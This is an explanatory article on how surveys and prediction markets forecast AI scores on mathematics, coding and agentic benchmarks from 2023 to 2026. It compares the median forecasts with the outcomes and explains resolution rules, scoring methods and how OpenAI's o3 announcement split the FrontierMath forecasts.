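# How forecasts of AI scores on reasoning and agentic benchmarks turned out, 2023 to 2026

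## The surveys, their respondents and how a forecast is scored

A forecast of an AI benchmark score predicts the highest score that any AI system will reach on a particular test by a particular date. Most of the forecasts that researchers collected before 2024 turned out too low. Since late 2024, the organisers of open surveys and standing expert panels have asked for similar forecasts on much harder tests of mathematics, coding, computer use, security and abstract puzzles. Many of the target dates have now passed, so it is possible to check whether the newer forecasts were also too low or whether forecasters overcorrected and predicted scores that were too high.

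A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problem reports from real Python projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. An AI system receives a report and the project's code, edits the code, and passes if the project's automated tests succeed. Its score is the percentage of tasks it passes. SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark because the system has to take many actions in a row. The best score, or state of the art, is the highest that any system has reached by a given date. One company's model may have the best score in March and another's in June, so a forecast of the best score has to account for the whole field, including how much effort companies put into the benchmark and whether they publish their results.

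Someone can forecast a benchmark score perfectly and still be wrong about how useful the system is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers of the software projects would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing solutions that AI agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not treat this as a fixed limit on the agents' ability, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human developer would.

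Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. It announced a much stronger successor, o3, that December, while a large forecasting survey was open.

### The AI Digest 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, people in the field were arguing over whether AI progress had hit a wall. In response, AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The survey was meant to get people to write down their expectations for 2025 in advance. Every question was optional, answers were private by default, and good forecasters could appear on a public leaderboard.

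The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. After filtering the data, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents. About half the questions concerned five benchmarks, and the rest dealt with OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models, AI company revenue and public concern about technology. The research organisation Epoch AI, which helped to review the results a year later, lists these starting scores:

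| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Starting score after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 software problems from GitHub | 55% | 71.7% |
| Cybench | 40 tasks from professional security competitions | 35% | unchanged |
| OSWorld | 369 everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | unchanged |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 24% |

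RE-Bench uses its own scale, on which 0 matches the starting code the system receives and 1 matches a human expert's reference solution. A system can score above 1 by beating that solution.

The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample. The organisers recruited mainly through X and a monthly newsletter. Some well-known AI researchers and forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, shared their answers and probably brought in some of their followers. Epoch AI described the group as fairly junior. Of the respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less.

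The organisers also asked respondents for the year by which there was a 50% chance of a machine that could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half named 2030 or earlier, and 90% named 2040 or earlier. Three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome for humanity above 10%. Epoch AI found that people who expected such machines before 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. It pointed out that this need not have been so, because someone can expect scores to rise sharply and still think they have little to do with human-level AI.

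General scepticism about AI is a poor explanation for any scores these respondents forecast too low, because few groups were less sceptical. Any forecasts they got about right are weak evidence of what most computer scientists would have predicted.

Scoring compares the median forecast with the outcome. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, each respondent gives a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The group's forecast is the median of those values, so a few extreme answers hardly change it. Respondents could also add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but most did not. On RE-Bench, 380 people gave a forecast and only 149 of them gave a valid interval. The number of forecasters also varied by question, with a low of 345 on Cybench, so the five medians do not come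 from exactly the same people.

### The o3 announcement as a dividing line

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about three weeks into the survey. The company reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and roughly 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Binksmith and colleagues report that forecasts submitted after the announcement were generally higher.

The survey's early respondents made their predictions for 2025 before o3, then the newest reasoning model, was announced, while later respondents had already seen its results. Of the 413 entries on the leaderboard, the AI Futures Project counts 138 from before the announcement and 275 from after it, so about two thirds of the answers behind a typical overall median came after the announcement. Low early answers and high late ones can balance out and make a median look accurate, so it is worth looking at the two groups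 separately wherever the organisers have published the split.

Some people who answered late may have missed o3 or discounted it. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores only several weeks after it opened, and Epoch AI noticed that some respondents who gave lower SWE-bench forecasts had started their reasoning from 55%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, instead sought specialists whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), it invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who work on technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Over the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy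 specialists. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The panel, known as LEAP, includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public alongside the experts. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of the panel's superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

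LEAP also pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. It adds prizes for accuracy, which the institute calculates with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

In any survey of this kind, the people who accept the invitation may not represent everyone the survey was meant to reach. Murphy and colleagues compared their respondents with their original target list. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the list. Employees of leading AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of the list. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented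 groups, which did not substantially change the results. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can't correct for differences in outlook unrelated to employer, age or affiliation.

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, each panellist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The panellist thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the first value, a 50% chance of falling below the second (the median) and a 75% chance of falling below the third. The range from the 25th to the 75th percentile is therefore a 50% interval, and should miss the outcome far more often than the 80% intervals in the AI Digest survey. This range differs from the spread between panellists, which shows how much their medians differ. Across the questions of the first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among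 them.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel repeatedly, in what it calls waves, to follow how each member's views change as the technology does. It launched the first wave in June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters took part in both that wave and the first, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

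That wave also shows how much LEAP's respondents differ from AI Digest's. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median LEAP expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. AI Digest's definition was if anything more demanding, because the system had to be cheaper than people, yet its respondents expected it about 20 years earlier. Waiting for a panel to agree might account for a few of those years, but hardly for all of them.

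AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 eleven to thirteen months ahead. LEAP's first wave took place in the summer of 2025, when about half the year's progress was already on record, so a smaller error from LEAP on the same benchmark would not prove that its respondents had better judgement.

### The 2026 survey and the public copies

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, closing it on 25 January that year. It again covers benchmark scores, along with revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its benchmark questions run to 31 December 2026, so any comparison with the outcome is provisional until then, unless AI has already passed the threshold in question.

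The organisers also posted their questions on two public sites. Metaculus combines individual forecasts into a community prediction, and Manifold is a play-money betting market whose prices serve as probabilities. Both stay open during the year, so their later figures reflect news that the survey's respondents could not have had. Some questions drew few forecasters. Only 11 people had forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) by June 2025, and nine people forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*

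One difficulty specific to Manifold is that traders bet on ranges somebody has to choose in advance. The top range in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* ran from 30% to 100%. Traders soon gave that range an 89% chance, so the forecast gave little information about the likely score. Manifold then opened a second market with finer ranges, explaining that AI had already exceeded expectations.

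### How a question resolves

Resolution is the official decision on what the outcome was, under rules that the organisers set in advance. The rules are needed because several people can look up "the best score on OSWorld" and find different numbers.

One reason is that different parties report scores. Under LEAP's rules for FrontierMath, the authority is Epoch AI, which runs that benchmark, and a member of the institute's staff has to confirm the figure. If Epoch AI has published nothing credible, the institute decides with the help of at least three outside experts. The organisers of the AI Digest survey made the decisions themselves. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of those decisions, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, an unrelated market on one of the same benchmarks, relied on official announcements by AI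 developers and barred entries that combine different approaches. Two questions about the same test and year could therefore have had different right answers.

Benchmarks also change. The AI Digest organisers tied their Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the original paper of August 2024, and LEAP tied its FrontierMath question to the problems that existed in April 2025. If Epoch AI altered those problems, the institute that runs LEAP would pay for a fresh run on the old set. The 2026 questions are looser. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* accepts a new set of tasks in place of the old one if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which uses an index that combines many benchmarks, lets the resolver adjust the figures if Epoch AI changes what they mean, or declare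 the result ambiguous. Fixing the version means the forecast is scored on the test it was made for, but there may be nobody willing to run that test later. Allowing a successor avoids this problem but introduces some guesswork.

Even when the tasks are identical, a model's score depends on how it is tested. A model usually works inside a scaffold, the software that lets it run code, use tools and try again. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model may process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the same models then performed significantly better.

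The questions also restrict which systems qualify. The AI Digest rules, as they appear in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, allow any scaffold or technique that gives the AI no systematic unfair advantage over the humans who took the test. They exclude pass@k, in which a system makes several attempts, the grader marks all of them, and the best one counts, because a programmer fixing a bug has no access to the hidden tests that decide whether the fix is right. A system may still produce many drafts and choose among them, as long as the grader doesn't do the choosing. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* also excludes pass@k, for the slightly different reason that the human volunteers on that test apparently had a single attempt each. Scores can also be disqualified if there is evidence that the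 test's answers were in a model's training data.

Because pass@k scores were excluded, Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which they understood to be the best of five attempts. Epoch AI's table of starting scores does include it.

The other condition is that an AI system's computing may not cost more than the wages of a person doing the same work to the same level. For 2026 the organisers specified how to calculate this limit. They rank the tasks by what a human would charge and add up the prices of the cheapest ones, counting as many tasks as the AI solved. For each task the AI failed, they then add the price of the most expensive task in that group. Suppose ten tasks would cost $10, $20, and so on up to $100, and the AI solves six. The cheapest six total $210 and the four failures add $60 each, so the AI's run must have cost no more than $450. The rule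 excludes records that a company achieved by spending enormous amounts on computing, but it depends on estimates of human cost that leave plenty of room for disagreement.

Some results arrive after the year ends, as when a company releases a model in December and an outside group tests it only in February. On Manifold, the 2026 time-horizon question lets the resolver decide whether to count such a result, provided the delay brought no unfair advantage, such as a scaffold that did not exist during the year. The Manifold copies of the 2025 OSWorld and SWE-bench questions had no such clause, yet Epoch AI changed its figure for the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after the year was over.

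### Signed error and gain ratio

Once a question has resolved, there are two simple ways to score the median forecast. In an invented example, the best system so far scores 20% on a benchmark, the median forecast for the end of the year is 50%, and the outcome is 65%.

The signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, here 65 − 50 = +15 percentage points. A positive error means that forecasters underpredicted and a negative one that they overpredicted. The gain ratio is the actual rise divided by the forecast rise:

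gain ratio = (outcome − start) / (forecast − start) = (65 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 1.5

The ratio of actual to expected progress was 1.5. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast, and a ratio below 1 means forecasters expected more progress than occurred.

An error of 15 points is serious if forecasters expected a rise of 10 points and minor if they expected 60. The ratio, unlike the signed error, accounts for this difference. It also allows comparison between percentage scores and RE-Bench scores, which use a different scale. However, the signed error can be calculated from the forecast and the actual score alone, while the ratio also requires the starting score, which people often disagree about.

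If a company had already reached 35% on the invented benchmark without the survey's organisers knowing, the forecast, the outcome and the error of +15 would stay the same. But the forecast rise would be only 15 points and the actual rise 30, so the ratio would go from 1.5 to 2. With a start of 45%, it would be 4. The ratio equals 1 plus the signed error divided by the forecast rise, so the same error moves it further from 1 as the start gets closer to the forecast. The same happens with overpredictions. If the outcome had been 44%, the ratio would be 0.8 from a start of 20% and 0.4 from a start of 40%. As long as the start is below the forecast, moving it never turns an underprediction into an overprediction. If the start equals the forecast, the ratio is undefined, and if the start is above the forecast, the ratio is meaningless.

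This problem affects three of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting score is 55%, or 62% by the end of December 2024, or 71.7% if o3's result is accepted. On Cybench, the organisers told respondents 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with o1. On FrontierMath, the starting score is either 2% or 24%. The higher figure comes from OpenAI's own testing, while the best score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 18.7%. Because 24% exceeds even the median forecast of the people who answered before o3, a gain ratio for that group only makes sense with 2% as the starting score.

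## Olympiad gold: forecasts made before reasoning models

Two large studies from 2022 and 2023, before any company had released a reasoning model, asked people to forecast when AI would match the best young mathematicians rather than what scores it would get. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and that December it solved every problem in the leading North American contest for undergraduates. Both results came sooner than the forecasts implied.

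### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the LEAP panel, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost two years before o1-preview.

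One of the 172 questions asked in which year an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students with six problems worth seven points each, split between two 4.5-hour sessions. An AI did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups thought it far more likely that the medal would come later.

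The tournament also covered three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Language models scored higher than expected on all three. Domain experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to the scores the models eventually reached, and superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

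These four events were related because general progress in language models helped with all of them, so it is more reasonable to treat them as one large surprise than as four separate ones. If they had been unrelated, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the result. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. Across the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

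Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But on the Olympiad question, assuming no change would have done worse than the forecasters, because it rules out a gold medal.

### A bet on the same event

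Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, had made a bet on Olympiad gold earlier in 2022. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits, and the 2023, 2024 and 2025 contests counted. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

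The bet came with a method for updating one's trust in each forecaster after the result. If someone trusts two forecasters equally and the event happens, they should give the one who said 16% twice the weight of the one who said 8% (16/8 = 2). If it doesn't happen, they should give the one who said 8% about 1.1 times the weight of the other (92/84). Christiano endorsed this method in general in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), but added that neither man had thought carefully about the question, so it would also be reasonable to change one's mind very little.

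By the same arithmetic, the domain experts in the tournament did better than the superforecasters by a ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. That is a noticeable advantage on AI questions, but the experts had still given the event only an 8.6% chance.

### What counted as gold

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. Each system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and earned 35 of 42 points, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. About 10% of human entrants reached gold that year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system had solved four problems and reached a silver-level score, but it needed two to three days of computation.

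*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a statement from the Olympiad's president confirming Google DeepMind's score. The company had given its model good solutions to other mathematics problems and some general tips on Olympiad problems. Human contestants prepare in much the same way, so this seems a weak reason to reject the result. The Forecasting Research Institute counted the companies' gold-medal scores as the outcome its forecasters had been asked about, although the companies didn't literally win medals.

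Other questions about Olympiad gold had stricter conditions. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) excludes systems that a company keeps to itself. In February 2025 its forecasters' median date was 7 April 2026. By September, after the two companies' success, the median had moved later, to 28 August 2026. That success did not resolve this question, so a forecaster who was years too late on the tournament's question could still turn out to be right on this one.

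Forecasts made closer to the event were much more accurate. In late 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was November 2025, although only 15 people had answered and the question required a publicly available model. On 12 July 2025, days before the announcements, Manifold's traders gave gold by the end of the year a 45% chance, on a question without that requirement. They had some reason for doubt, since leading language models had scored below 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest used to choose the American team, in a test that one trader had cited earlier that year.

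By July, however, models already on sale were close to gold-medal level. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes a test of public models on the 2025 problems. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one medium-difficulty problem when given four attempts, and nearly got full marks on two easier ones. Epoch AI's writer thought such models already nearly had the ability that won the gold medal. Gold had looked very unlikely in 2022, but by the summer of 2025 it was a fairly modest step.

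At the 2025 Olympiad, all the systems failed on the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In mid-January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. In July, several AI systems got a perfect score of 42.

### The 2023 survey and the Putnam competition

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023, and 15% of those contacted replied. It covered 39 tasks, with about 250 answers for each. One task was to do as well as the best human entrants in the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a six-hour exam for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

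The surveyed researchers estimated when the task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the date the median respondent would have named.

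For the Putnam task, that date fell late in the ten-year range, which ended in about 2033. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues chart 33 tasks that researchers expected within the decade, and only three come after the Putnam. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had not clearly changed the Putnam forecast. It was about three years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 edition, but the margin of error ran from five years later to eleven years earlier. Over the same period, the forecast date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved earlier by 13 years.

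The actual wait was a little over two years. On 6 December 2025, 4,335 students took the Putnam exam. The top score was 110 out of 120, the average about 10 and the median 2, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). An official proctor gave the problems to the start-up Axiom during the exam, and its system, AxiomProver, solved all 12, according to the company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). AxiomProver wrote the proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

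AxiomProver finished only eight of the 12 problems before the exam ended. At ten points per problem, those eight would be worth 80 points, well below the best student's score. The survey's task description sets no explicit time limit, but someone who thinks the students' six-hour limit should apply could argue that AxiomProver fell short. That comparison disadvantages AxiomProver, though, because students can write ordinary prose and skip obvious steps. One of its proofs ran to 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes, although Axiom's mathematicians had the same basic idea and could have explained it in a couple of paragraphs.

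A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had already scored 118 out of 120 on an earlier Putnam exam on which the best human got 90, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. An article from United Nations University dates the model's release to 27 November 2025, just before the new exam. AxiomProver's result is the better test because its problems were unseen, while the older ones were already public. The forecast also looks worse under the survey's definition of feasibility. Axiom had been building its system for only a few months, so a laboratory with far more money could presumably have begun earlier and succeeded within a year.

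Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected to wait much longer, 22 years, until 2045, for AI that routinely chooses and proves theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, according to Planned Obsolescence. In January the blog's author had given only a 20% chance that AI would write a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of the year. By August the author considered the mathematics good enough but wasn't sure that AI could explain it well enough for a journal. The 2045 forecast already looks far too late, even though the survey's task also requires AI to choose what to prove, and to do so routinely.

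### What is missing for 2023 and 2024

These forecasts are weak evidence of what people expected in the two years before o1-preview and o3. The researchers' survey collected dates, and the prediction sites' questions on mathematics sometimes had few traders. Manifold's *By 2028, AI can perform as well as the best human entrants* copied the survey's Putnam wording and stood at 28% in September 2024. A related market on a perfect Putnam score before 2028 stood at 45%, even though a perfect score would necessarily match the best humans. Another, on a perfect score before 2030, stood at 43% despite allowing two more years. Too few people were trading to correct these contradictions, so the figures can't be taken as a considered view.

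None of these forecasts gives a year-end score for a newer test such as SWE-bench or GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), so they can't show whether people had begun to expect faster progress on such tests before reasoning models appeared. If forecasts for 2025 are better than those from 2022, ChatGPT and GPT-4 may explain part of the improvement, and this evidence can't separate their effect from that of o1 and o3.

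### Missed dates and missed scores

These misses are not directly comparable with errors on the one-year forecasts that began in late 2024, because the same misjudgment of the speed of progress produces a larger error in years when the milestone is expected further in the future. If AI improves steadily and twice as fast as forecasters expect, a milestone they placed ten years away arrives five years early, while one they placed two years away arrives one year early. If they forecast next year's benchmark score with the same mistaken belief, the actual gain is twice the forecast gain, which is a gain ratio of 2.

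For the Putnam, dividing the expected wait (up to ten years) by the actual wait (two years and two months) gives at most about 4.6. This is something closer to a gain ratio, but it assumes steady progress, and AI's progress in mathematics wasn't steady. A forecast over several years also leaves time for somebody to invent a new training method, as happened with reasoning models, whereas respondents to a one-year survey can already see most of the methods that will matter and sometimes, as with o3, the results.

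The format of a date question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years matching fixed probabilities, and the other half for the probabilities matching fixed years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. A forecast error of several years can therefore be smaller than the difference between two reasonable ways of asking the question.

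Forecasts of dates also make forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast that was too late shows up as soon as the event happens, but one that was too early doesn't show up until the predicted date has passed. In 2026, a list of settled long-range forecasts will therefore contain too many underpredictions. The tournament's three benchmark questions largely avoid this problem because they were about scores, and the forecasts for them were also too low. A question about a benchmark score on 31 December 2025 avoids it completely, because it resolves that day whether AI has done better or worse than expected.

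## FrontierMath: an accurate median made of two opposite errors

AI Digest's 2025 survey asked for the best score AI would reach by 31 December 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The median of 353 forecasts was 40%, and Epoch AI gives the outcome as 40.7%. Forecasters in 2022 had thought AI very unlikely to win Olympiad gold by 2025, so people appeared to have become much better at predicting AI's progress in mathematics.

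But respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 guessed about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed about 10 points too high. Epoch AI has since found errors in 42% of the problems, which makes it less clear what the 40.7% score measured.

### The problems and who has seen them

Mathematicians wrote new problems for FrontierMath in fields from number theory to algebraic geometry, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Tier 4 came out in July 2025, after the survey closed, so the survey's question covers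 only Tiers 1 to 3.

The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published 12 of them as samples. It scores models on the remaining 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4.

The model submits a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a grader compares this with a stored answer. Unlike a contestant at the Olympiad or in the Putnam, the model doesn't have to prove anything. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The model can run code while it works, and has a budget of a million tokens (fragments of words) per problem. Binksmith and colleagues told their respondents that the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics is below 1%. A model can still reach the right answer through an informal argument that mathematicians wouldn't accept as a proof, or with help from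 the literature. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint.

Stored answers make grading quick and objective. However, if the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to all 290 scored problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the rest. OpenAI's funding and access create a conflict of interest, since its models have set several of the records.

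If OpenAI's access gave it an unfair advantage, its models should score higher on the problems it had access to. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same Tier 4 pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 50% of the held-out problems and 18% of the rest. So there is no good evidence that OpenAI's access inflated its scores, although 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1 to 3 are too few to rule out a small advantage.

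### Forecasts before and after o3

People who answered the survey in its first three weeks had good reasons to expect a low score. The best result was 2%, which Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each reached in a single preliminary run. The survey's background material quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that in the near term only a domain expert, or perhaps a graduate student working with AI and algebra software, could solve such problems. But OpenAI's o1-preview, which had scored only 1%, solved some problems more reliably than other models in a small test with repeated attempts, and the organisers expected it to improve on its score with more trials.

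Then OpenAI announced o3, which scored roughly 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because a median 30% below the outcome of about 40% in relative terms would be about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% was already above the early median. The early median was therefore about 10%, and the late median about 50%.

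From a start of 2%, the early group's gain ratio is between 4 and 5. That is about as bad as the ratio of roughly 4.6 for the 2023 Putnam forecast, even though the early respondents were unusually confident about AI and o1-preview, a reasoning model, had been available for almost three months. The late group, starting from 24%, has a ratio of about 0.6, because it expected a rise of 26 points and the actual rise was about 17.

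Simple arithmetic shows how these two groups could have produced a median of 40%. About a third of the survey's respondents answered before o3. If the same was true of this question, there were about 118 early forecasts and 235 late ones, and the overall median was the 177th lowest. Suppose 106 of the early forecasts (90%) were below 40%. The overall median would then be 40% if about 70 of the late forecasts (30%) were also below 40%. On these assumptions, the survey's accurate median matched the forecast of a fairly cautious late respondent. The early forecasts, which o3 had made obsolete, pulled the median down from 50% to roughly the right place.

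The mix of early and late respondents depended on when people happened to fill in the survey. If the survey had closed the day before OpenAI's announcement, the median would have been about 10%, and if it had opened the day after, about 50%. With equal numbers of early and late respondents, and the same 90% of early forecasts below 40%, the median would have been only as high as the lowest tenth of late forecasts. There is no reason to expect the mix in the next survey to produce an accurate median.

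The 80% intervals look better than the medians. Of the 132 valid intervals, 76.5% contained the outcome and about 31 missed it. If a third of these intervals, about 44, also came from early respondents, at least 13 of those must have contained the outcome of 40.7%. Some people whose central estimate was far too low evidently knew how uncertain it was. Still, all 132 intervals were for the same outcome, so this result is little evidence of whether these forecasters' intervals are generally the right width.

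The forecast also matched the outcome more closely than the benchmark can reliably measure. With 290 problems, a score near 40% has a standard error of about three points, so a second run could easily have produced 38% or 43%. Technical faults also affect scores. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38%, ten of the 290 problems failed repeatedly because of errors in the connection to the model, and Epoch counted them as wrong.

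### Two measurements of o3

The organisers' 24% figure for o3 was partly an estimate. Binksmith and colleagues got it by interpolating between cost estimates, and marked it as unconfirmed because they didn't know whether o3's computing had cost more than human labour would have. The underlying result came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas the 40.7% outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, on which o3 had scored only about 18.7%.

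Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests and can only suggest reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more compute on each problem. The problem sets also differed. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, and Epoch AI used the 290 from February 2025.

This could explain much of the late group's error. Its median respondent read that the best score was 24% and forecast about 50%. If they had read 18.7% and still expected a rise of 26 points, they would have forecast about 45%, and the error would have been less than half as large. If they had read 18.7% and expected the score to roughly double, they would have forecast about 39%, slightly too low. Epoch AI concluded that people had updated a little too much on o3, but it's at least as plausible that they updated sensibly on a score that Epoch AI's own tests would not have produced.

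By the end of the year, the two testers' scores were nearly the same. OpenAI reported 40.3% for its new GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities* (2025). GPT-5.2 probably also achieved the official 40.7%, since Aigazine lists two GPT-5.2 settings above 40% on Tiers 1 to 3.

On 13 November 2025, seven weeks before the deadline, Epoch AI raised the token budget in its own test tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It then reran some of the strongest recent models. Even two Epoch AI scores from the same year may therefore not be strictly comparable, and nobody answering the survey in January could have accounted for the change.

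### The prediction sites during 2025

People answering the public copies of the question could revise their forecasts as results came in. Their early forecasts were even higher than those of the survey's late respondents. In February 2025, the median of 15 forecasters on Metaculus was 65.7%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%, well above the outcome. Later, when 22 people had taken part, the Metaculus estimate was 42.4%.

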